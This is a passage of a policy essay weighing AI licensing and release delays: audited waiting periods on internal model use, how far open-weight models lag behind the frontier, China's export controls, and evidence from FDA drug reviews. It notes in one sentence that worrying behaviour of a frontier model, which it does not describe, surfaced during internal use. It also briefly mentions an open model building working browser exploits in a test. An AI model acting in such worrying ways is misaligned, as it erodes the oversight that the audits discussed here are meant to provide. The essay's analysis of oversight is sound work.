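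The usual reply is that a company that waits alone gives up its lead. Parekh relays Amodei's point that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of its closest competitor. If each wait delayed it in full, six 14-day waits, or 84 days in total, would use up almost the whole lead, and 60-day waits would use it up during the second generation. The competitor would then set the pace, so AI as a whole would slow down by much less than Anthropic had. A company can therefore lose its position through a delay too short to make the world much safer. A rule for every American developer would keep them from losing ground to each other by waiting, but not to foreign developers.

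Amodei also wants to stay in front because he thinks a leading company can spread good safety practices through the industry, since its competitors copy what attracts customers and staff. He concedes that a company that isn't leading can do this too, though less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this concession in his reply to the essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself, and that it could still set an example from second place.

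That is a good answer to the claim that influence requires a lead, but not to the worry that a less careful company would take over the frontier. Whether Anthropic should wait longer on its own depends on how much more careful it is than its competitors, how closely they follow it, and how dangerous the next models are. Häggström thinks the danger is so great that the other two factors hardly matter. For someone less certain, the 14-day wait makes most sense as a trial. Lifland, who wants a longer wait, also values the practice Anthropic will get in working under one.

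### How anyone would check

Customers notice when a company releases a model early, but not when its researchers use one early, so a waiting period on internal use needs inspectors with access to the company's systems.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to start the clock. During training, a developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. It would send an auditor a hash of each one it wanted to use, which is a short code computed from the model's exact parameters. The company could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, such as an attack by a harmful model that a new model could stop, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint for that purpose.

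Under annawang's plan, the developer could keep training a model while waiting to release it. If the plan paused training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Their methods would also keep improving during the pause, so progress might jump when training resumed.

A hash proves which version of the model the developer filed and when, but not that staff didn't use it. To check that, an auditor would need records of who used the model and for what, and a way to confirm that the records were complete. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators, including METR, what it calls "employee-like access", which is probably the best starting point. These evaluators could compare the usage records with the company's computing records and interview staff.

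They would also have to judge what the work was for. A researcher might use a new model to make training more stable, which could help with both safety and capabilities. If the company made that judgment itself, it could exempt much of its capability research by calling it safety work. annawang's version is easier to enforce because it bars all internal use except safety testing. But Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview during internal use, so a strict ban might postpone some of the discoveries that the delay is meant to allow.

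Amodei's wording makes models wait if they have significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of them significant alone. annawang would compare each new checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains would add up until they triggered the rule. That requires reliable measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these are becoming harder to make in the area the rule concerns.

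Developers' own judgements are a weak substitute. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one leading indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When a result is this close to the threshold, the company shouldn't decide whether its own waiting period has begun. The agency that does decide would need the evidence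 that Anthropic redacted from METR's public report.

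## Whether delay moves development abroad or to open weights

Critics often warn that a licensing delay would drive AI abroad. They may mean that developers would move to a country without the delay, that foreign developers would catch up, that users would switch to foreign or open-weight models, or only that a product would reach one country later than others. One of these could happen without the rest. For example, a year-long hold might lead many customers to switch to Chinese models even if every American developer stayed in the United States.

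| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Developers relocate | Companies under the rule move staff, training or headquarters abroad more often than similar companies outside it |
| Rivals catch up | Foreign models get closer to the developer's best internal model, not just to the best one on sale |
| Users switch | Customers of the delayed product buy more foreign or open-weight AI than similar customers do, and keep doing so after the delay ends |
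| One market waits | The same product launches later in the country with the rule, and the rule is the reason |

No frontier developer seems to have left the United States over the holds of 2026, but no company would move its laboratories to avoid a delay of 13 or 19 days. A permanent law would be a better test of whether delay moves development abroad.

Moving abroad would also achieve little under many release rules. If a law forbids the sale of unreviewed models to Americans, a company in Singapore has to obey it too unless it gives up its American customers. The EU's AI Act similarly covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. A licence requirement for training gives developers a better reason to leave, because they could train abroad and still sell at home, but they would need enough computing power there. Bogaart, Mantell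 and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A developer could rent some foreign data centres, but it couldn't quickly replace the computing power it uses at home.

### How far behind the best open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

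That figure depends on the measurement date. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3.

In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put it between GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

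The two estimates differ partly because they measure different skills and partly because Epoch published its estimate 19 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The evidence is mixed on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch's results suggest that they are. In May, Epoch put the general lag since January at four months on average. But CAISI found the reverse for an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. Its overall ability matched that of an American model from December 2025, while its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026.

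| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

The general figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Raschka. The British figure comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

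For practical work, open-weight models probably lag by more than three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make their models look better than they are. When Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined work, according to Mantell and Stewart.

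People can't necessarily run a downloadable model at home. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to Tech Policy Press. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The lag for someone running a model privately on one card may therefore be much longer than three months, but a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware needed for the most capable models.

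The lag also varies widely for reasons unrelated to licensing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months on another version of a general index, and swings that large would hide the effect of a two-week hold.

### What a hold does to the lead

Suppose open-weight developers will match a new American model 93 days after its developer finishes it, whatever the government does. If the model is released immediately, its users have 93 days before anyone can download an equally capable one. Each day the government holds the model back shortens that period by a day. The table also gives the result for a lag of 195 days, the middle of Epoch's range for cybersecurity.

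| Length of hold | Users' advantage if the lag is 93 days | Users' advantage if the lag is 195 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 195 days |
| 30 days | 63 days | 165 days |
| 60 days | 33 days | 135 days |
| 90 days | 3 days | 105 days |

With a three-month lag, a 30-day hold leaves users with about two months' advantage, and a 90-day hold leaves them with almost none. The developer's research lead may not change, since its staff can use the model throughout the hold. That lead may also be longer than 93 days, because Raschka counts only public models and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

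Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are a bad way to judge a licensing law. If Washington delayed the release of every closed model by 30 days, Raschka's method would eventually show the lag falling from 93 days to 63, even if open-weight developers had made no extra progress, and critics would probably say that China was catching up.

How far open models lag depends on which release date is used for the closed model. Epoch dates Mythos Preview to April, but the public didn't get a model of that class until June 9. An open model that matched it in mid-October would have been about six months behind counting from April, or four counting from June.

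Subtracting the hold from the lag also assumes that rivals keep to their own schedule. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. A rival that relies on distillation can't start until it can use the American model, so a 30-day hold would delay it by up to 30 days too, and users would keep most of their 93-day advantage. Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much of their progress comes from distillation, so the figures in the table are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

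A hold meant to prevent misuse also stops working once attackers can download an equally capable model. In June, Tom Uren argued in a Lawfare newsletter that open-weight advances had made the debate over Mythos moot. That was premature, at least by Epoch's scores. In October, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best open model was still below it, at 160 to 165. The 63-day hold on Mythos Preview ended well before an equally capable model was freely available.

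Attackers don't always need the best model. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had been published but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Holding back a frontier model can't prevent such attacks, because GLM-5.3 is already public, so getting fixes to users faster would help much more.

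### When delays add up

Delays to successive releases add up only if each review also postpones the next model. Let *L* be the lag, *H* the length of each hold, and *d* the number of days by which each review postpones the completion of the next model. The users' advantage with the *n*th model is then

$$A_n = L - H - (n-1)\,d$$

The table shows the results for a 93-day lag and a 30-day hold, assuming that rivals keep improving at the same pace and that officials review every model.

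| Model | Research unaffected (*d* = 0) | Research slowed a little (*d* = 5) | Research stops during review (*d* = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63 days | 63 days | 63 days |
| Second | 63 days | 58 days | 33 days |
| Third | 63 days | 53 days | 3 days |
| Fourth | 63 days | 48 days | −27 days |

A negative number means that users could download an equally good model 27 days before the American one came out. For that to happen after only four generations, the review would have to halt work on the next model entirely, which a release licence doesn't do. Losing revenue and user feedback may slow the research slightly, so *d* is probably small but above zero. Waiting periods on AI-assisted research, by contrast, are meant to increase *d*.

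Delays can also grow when examiners can't keep up. Suppose one team needs 30 days to test each model and developers submit a new one every 20 days. The second model waits 10 days for testing to start, the third waits 20, and the tenth waits 90. With its own 30 days of testing, the tenth model comes out 120 days late, which is more than Raschka's whole lag. This can happen even if research continues without interruption, and a second team of examiners would prevent the queue. A law that sets a 30-day review period without funding enough staff could therefore shorten users' lead by much more than 30 days.

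### China's own controls

Chinese developers may face limits on what they can release, though American critics of licensing tend to assume otherwise. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI-driven tools that write malicious code and of the core technology of large models trained on especially sensitive national data. It would also restrict exports of AI-driven tools that help find software flaws.

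The lists are still a draft, but companies already have to register before they export any of the technologies on them. The Commerce Ministry said in an interview, CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that these exports include transferring a technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign company take control of the Chinese company that owns it. Requiring registration for such takeovers would make it harder for a Chinese developer to relocate quietly.

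So far the rules have hardly slowed anyone. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that, once the list is final, companies that publish AI technology as open source will get automatic licences almost as soon as they file. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports, citing an account linked to state television, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had finished registering by October 22, six days after the rule took effect. Yicai also reports that MiniMax's registration covers some unreleased models, according to the company's notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. If a company can register a model before finishing it, registration need not delay the release. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that companies can continue business "as usual".

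The rules also don't restrict most foreign customers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners can still use a Chinese model through a website, app or API. Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers the model itself or installs it on servers abroad. Chinese rules would therefore not stop an American business from switching to a hosted Chinese model during a licensing delay.

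China's registration rule has not stopped the best open models from coming out, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after it took effect. The rule does control release, but its checks concern where technology goes, and the ministry has not described anything like a month of safety testing. American developers therefore have little reason to expect Chinese developers to face a similar delay.

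The shortage of computing power probably slows Chinese developers more. They have about a tenth of the computing power installed since 2022, which leaves them fewer chips for training new models and serving customers. An American licensing delay would not relieve that shortage, except that Chinese companies that won customers during the delay might have more money for chips.

### Whether China's best models will stay open

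Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to stop giving their best models away. In April 2026, the Taipei Times described Alibaba's retreat from open models as a way to escape ruinous price competition, and noted that ByteDance had never published its models' weights. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* said the government probably would not spend the billions needed to keep open development going, but companies might still publish weaker models cheaply, partly through distillation.

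Security concerns may push Beijing in the same direction. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, or even barring their public release. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable.

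Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace disagrees. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, he thinks open models bring the Communist Party too many political advantages for it to give them up. The October rules support Sheehan for now, since the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases. But the rules also include a list of restricted technologies, which officials could enforce more strictly later.

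If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models, open models would fall further behind the frontier, but China's lag would stay the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain public because nobody can recall its weights, but future open models might come mostly from companies such as Amazon, whose Ergo was about six months behind. A 90-day hold would then leave users of American models with about three months' advantage over the best open models, but almost none over a hosted Chinese model as good as Kimi. Critics of delay should therefore use separate lag estimates for China and for open weights.

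### Where users went

The June holds could have shown whether customers would leave American models, but nobody seems to have published a measurement. Fortune's article, written while Fable 5 was offline, compares the price and quality of Chinese models without showing that anyone switched. According to The Strategist, Z.ai released a new open model the day after foreigners lost access to Fable, so an alternative was available, but this doesn't show that customers took it. Chinese models were also much cheaper than American ones, so many customers had a reason to switch even without the holds.

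A marketplace that sells access to many companies' models could find out more by comparing customers who used Fable during its first three days with similar customers who didn't, and following both groups through June and July. If the Fable users bought more Chinese AI during the hold, the hold caused a loss, which was temporary if they went back afterwards and more serious if they stayed away.

Even that study would provide little evidence about a general licensing law, because the June measures hit one company at a time. A customer who loses one American model can usually find another that is almost as good. Mantell and Stewart reported that in October the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of each other on Epoch's general index. Open models had been eight points behind the frontier on average earlier in the year. So when officials hold back one company's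 model, its American competitors are likely to gain the most. If officials held back every new American model, customers would have to choose between older American models and newer foreign ones, and more of them might choose the foreign ones.

The best evidence on users comes from Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the work of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

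To see how people in Italy recovered from the ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They combined data from other countries to estimate what these would have been in Italy without the ban. Italian use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose significantly. People apparently regained access to ChatGPT quickly but lost some working time doing so.

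The early estimate of a 50% drop in output is uncertain. In a later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The estimate is therefore a poor basis for predicting how much a licensing delay would reduce output, especially now that programmers rely on AI far more than they did in 2023.

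The ban also differed from a licensing delay in two ways. Italians lost a tool they already used, as Fable's customers did in June, whereas a delay before release interrupts nobody's work. And Italians could still reach ChatGPT by hiding their location, because it was running in other countries. If a developer has not released a model anywhere, impatient users have to choose another product.

### Products that reach Europe late

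The clearest examples of delay without developers relocating come from Europe, where companies have repeatedly launched AI products months after launching them elsewhere.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |

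None of these products was waiting for an AI licence. Google postponed Bard after the Irish data protection regulator said it hadn't received enough information about privacy. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, but it also added several European languages when it launched there, so translation may explain part of the delay. In 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.2 versions that could interpret images, but its licence gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use them directly. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

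No official was examining the models for dangerous abilities during the European gaps, yet these were much longer than the American holds of 2026. Uncertainty about what regulators would accept can evidently delay a product for longer than a month of testing would. The gaps mostly hurt European users, and they are poor evidence that regulation drives out developers, since Google, Anthropic, Apple and Meta were already based in the United States.

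If the United States alone required a review before release to Americans, developers could launch abroad first, and Americans would wait as Europeans have. That would defeat a review meant to prevent hacking, because someone in another country could use the new model against an American hospital while the hospital still waited for access. To help prevent such attacks, the rule would have to stop American developers from releasing the model anywhere before the review. Nobody could then avoid the delay by pretending to be abroad, but foreign customers would have a reason to look for a supplier that American officials don't control.

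## What drug approval shows about slow and hurried reviews

Nobody measured the losses the AI holds of 2026 caused or the harm they prevented, but economists have tried to measure both for drug reviews since the 1970s. Researchers can follow hundreds of approved drugs for years and estimate what patients lost by waiting and what went wrong later. In 2024 the FDA took a median of 11.7 months from submission to approve a new drug, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*.

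### The two errors

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a good one off the market. A stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Longer testing can make both rarer, but patients then wait longer for every good drug.

| Policy | Harmful drugs approved | Good drugs refused | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient standard | 6 | 4 | 6 months |
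| Strict standard | 2 | 20 | 6 months |
| Longer tests | 2 | 4 | 12 months |

Compared with the lenient standard, longer tests keep four additional harmful drugs off the market but delay 76 good ones by six months each, or 38 years in total. The longer tests are worthwhile if selling one harmful drug does more damage than withholding a good one for nine and a half years.

Officials get more blame for a bad approval than for a needless delay, so they may choose longer tests even when the extra testing isn't worthwhile. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) gives the example of Oraflex, an arthritis drug that came off the market in 1982 after poisoning 61 British and 11 American patients. The FDA had approved it on a fast track, partly on foreign evidence, and critics demanded stricter rules. Some patients said Oraflex had helped them as no other drug had, but the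 harm they suffered from losing it was much harder to see.

An official can even become a hero by delaying a drug. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept asking for more evidence instead of approving thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, very few of them American. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress responded to the disaster by passing a much stricter drug law.

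### The 1962 drug law

Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days. The 1962 law ended this automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the FDA to license a drug before selling it. It also made companies prove that a drug worked and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

Companies then introduced far fewer new drugs. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, count 233 new chemical compounds in 1957–1961 but only 76 in 1967–1971. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of the fall the law had caused. He related the number of new drugs before 1962 to earlier demand, measured by things like prescriptions and spending on doctors. He used that relationship to predict how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the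 law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. According to Gieringer, Peltzman put the cost to consumers at $350 million to $450 million and the benefits at $100 million.

The FDA at first replied that important new drugs were still arriving as often as before. But Peltzman had checked expert ratings from hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association. The ratings suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law, so the drugs it kept off the market can't have been mainly useless.

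The bigger weakness is that Peltzman blamed the law for the entire shortfall. Grabowski and colleagues point out that his model accounts for demand for drugs but not for how hard they were to discover. Companies may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s, or become more careful after thalidomide. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies would have tested fewer risky drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". The slowdown began some months before the law, and it happened abroad too. Peltzman also valued drugs by what they earned, although worthless medicines have often sold very well.

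Regulation still probably kept some good drugs from patients. Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, estimated that regulation had cut the rate of new drugs by 60%. US government auditors found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States. Peltzman was probably right that the law had a substantial cost, but his figure is too uncertain to use in other calculations.

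Much of the burden of the 1962 drug law came from the new trials that companies had to run, rather than from waiting for officials. One estimate put the cost of developing a drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. A month-long safety review of an AI model, with no duty to prove the model useful, is closer to the 1938 law. Under that law, companies were introducing about 47 new compounds a year by the late 1950s. Reviews at that time still took seven months on average, despite the 60-day limit, because the FDA could send back an application as incomplete and restart the count.

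### What user fees bought

By the 1970s the FDA often took two years or more to review a drug. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, companies pay for reviews, and the FDA uses the money to hire staff and aims to meet deadlines. The usual targets became six months for priority drugs, which treat conditions that have no other good treatment or greatly improve on existing drugs, and ten months for most others. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

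*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In the paper's statistical model, which accounts for the deadlines, each extra employee was associated with a rise of about 0.1% in a pending drug's chance of approval in any given month, a large effect when an agency adds over a thousand people. Staff and deadlines arrived together, so nobody can say exactly how much of the 14-month improvement came from each. But a shortage of reviewers evidently caused part of the old delay. Time spent waiting for a reviewer does not protect patients, and fees could shorten the same kind of queue for AI models.

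Events in 2025 complicate this account. Thousands of people left the FDA, yet The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* reports that reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 new drugs approved that year. But that figure leaves out drugs still awaiting a decision or sent back. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* describes a bank's analysis that found more missed deadlines in the third quarter, when the approval rate fell to 73% from an average of about 87%. The effects of the staff losses may also take more than a year to appear, since many drugs approved in 2025 had been under review since 2024.

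Reviewers can also save time by starting early. Under a programme for cancer drugs, the FDA looks at some of the data before the company files its full application. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals*, a study of 146 new uses for existing drugs, found that these reviews took roughly half as long as other priority cancer reviews. That overstates the saving, because the official review time leaves out the early work, but patients still benefit if the FDA does that work while the company is finishing its application.

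### Life-years gained and lost

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to measure whether the faster reviews after 1992 were worth their risks. Using drug sales, they estimated that earlier access gave patients and companies a gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the losses, they counted every drug submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that faster review was to blame for all of the withdrawals and that none of these drugs had helped anyone. Even so, they put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years of life.

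These figures strongly favor faster review, but the 56,000 depends on voluntary reports of side effects. Such reports miss most cases, and the FDA warns against using them to estimate how often a drug causes harm. The error matters most for Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. The estimate based on these reports was 1,349 deaths. David Graham and colleagues compared the medical records of Californian patients on Vioxx with those of patients on similar drugs, and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationally. If 44% were fatal, at least 38,700 people died. At Philipson's own figure of 16.2 years of life lost per death, Vioxx alone took 627,000 to 998,000 years of life.

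Even the lowest figure in Graham's estimate of deaths is twice the largest gain that Philipson and colleagues found from faster review of all drugs combined. Graham's range is wide, though, and an FDA official dismissed the deaths as the output of a mathematical model.

A slower review might also have approved Vioxx, so this doesn't prove that the faster system was a mistake. Leaving aside the other withdrawn drugs, whether faster review was worthwhile depends on the chance that a slower review would have stopped Vioxx. That chance had to be below 49% if we assume the largest gain and the smallest Vioxx loss, or below 14% if we assume the smallest gain and the largest loss. Nobody knows the real chance. Faster review can therefore look good on average over hundreds of approvals even if one error was large enough to cancel the gains.

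### Approvals just before a deadline

User fees also gave the FDA a new reason to hurry, because it risked losing fee money if it missed too many deadlines. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, while a worse decision might not be noticed for years. The FDA's old bias toward waiting could then become a bias toward approving drugs whose deadlines were near.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, against 3% of all other drugs. A severe problem meant withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter's corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted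 leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed some.

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few of them would noticeably change the result.

Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with more data. They found that deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals. Priority drugs with a six-month deadline were eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. The team also followed 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers suspect that the rush cuts short the final discussions, when officials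 settle the warnings and decide how to explain the risks to doctors.

The economists Schick, Lanthier and the FDA's Clark Nardinelli also rejected this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the 2012 data contain clear errors and the analysis omits obvious factors that could explain the pattern. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link.

One possible explanation is that reviewers finish easy drugs early and leave difficult ones until the deadline. A more recent study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, gives this some support. It covered 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and, in a later subset of 260, measured how soon the FDA had to act on a safety problem. The FDA acted sooner on drugs it had hurried through special programmes, but also on drugs it had reviewed for more than 400 days. Officials probably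 took longer over those drugs because they were already worried about them, not because a long review makes a drug dangerous.

Other evidence favours Carpenter. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports on a separate study of 222 drugs, which also linked near-deadline approval to more safety problems. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, though no rule requires it. Those drugs later had more serious side effects, including deaths. A drug's own risks don't depend on the date its review ends, so hard cases are a less convincing explanation here, although officials may still choose which files to clear before a holiday.

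Rushing to finish a review probably does some harm, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to rely on the threefold figure.

A later warning does not always mean that the FDA should have waited. *Special FDA designations for drug development*, a review of the FDA's faster programmes, reports that priority drugs were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval. But their median benefit was about 64 days of healthy life per patient, against less than three days for drugs that went through standard review. Patients may reasonably accept more uncertainty for a benefit that large. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 had some later safety action, but companies withdrew only two for safety reasons.

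### How far the comparison with AI goes

The findings about how officials behave should apply best to AI licensing. An AI agency could also have too few examiners, and its officials could fear blame for a bad release and rush to finish reviews before a deadline. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours approval regulation for frontier AI, recommends putting several other measures in place first.

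Estimates of the harm from delaying drug approvals are a poor guide to the harm from delaying AI releases. An AI developer can use an unreleased model for research, so a release delay may not postpone later discoveries, whereas a company can't use an unapproved drug to invent the next one. AI models also go out of date much faster than drugs, which may remain useful for decades. By Raschka's measure, an open-weight model matched the best public closed models after about three months, and a review as long as the FDA's would take almost four times that long.

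The drug studies also leave out one of the main benefits people want from an AI delay, which is time to prepare. While officials review a model that is good at hacking, banks and software makers can repair their systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. Hospitals have little to do to prepare for a painkiller under FDA review. Philipson's comparison doesn't count this benefit, so his results can't show that a similar delay would do more harm than good for AI.

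Drug reviewers have better evidence than AI examiners. They can see whether patients who got a drug in a trial lived longer than those who didn't, while AI examiners have no agreed measure of how safe a model is in general. But KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports that most of the main trials behind approvals involved fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. The safety problems in the study that Brennan describes took a median of 4.2 years to emerge. An AI model might be obsolete by then, but the developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it from the first day and may find faults much sooner.

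It will also be harder to learn whether AI reviews are too fast or too slow. Carpenter's 2008 comparison used 314 drugs approved over 13 years, and its findings were still open to dispute. An agency that reviewed 20 frontier models a year would need almost 16 years to collect as many cases, and the models would change so much that the early cases would be poor evidence about the later ones.

Drugs and AI models also differ in who gets hurt. Gieringer proposed letting patients take unapproved drugs if they had clear warnings about the risks. This has some appeal when the person who takes the risk is the one harmed by a bad choice. It doesn't work for a model that helps with cyberattacks, because a hospital under attack never agreed to the risk. A warning label wouldn't protect the hospital, and it would give the attacker useful information.

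The harm from a drug also grows with the number of people who take it, and it largely stops growing when they stop. Vioxx did enormous damage because millions of people took it for up to five years before Merck withdrew it. Detecting the harm sooner would have limited the damage even if the original review had been no better. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale. Among drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years before the change to 1.8 years after it, but the study that found this wasn't designed to show cause, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

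A hosted AI model is even easier to withdraw than a drug, so it is reasonable to approve one on less evidence, as long as somebody is watching for problems and no single early failure would be catastrophic. If a model's weights are released openly, an error as serious as Vioxx would continue for as long as people kept running their copies, so the drug record does not support hurrying the approval of open-weight releases.

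## How long a review should take

Lawmakers can set the length of a review in three ways. They can make every model wait for a fixed period, give examiners a deadline after which the developer may release the model anyway, or impose no time limit and allow release only when the evidence is good enough.

With a fixed period, everybody knows the release date in advance, so a bank can plan its repairs and a developer can plan its launch. But a modest upgrade waits as long as a model with alarming new skills. If the period is 30 days and the examiners finish in 12, the other 18 days serve no purpose unless outside defenders use them. If the examiners find a serious fault on day 29, the period ends before anyone can check the repair.

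### A deadline with release by default

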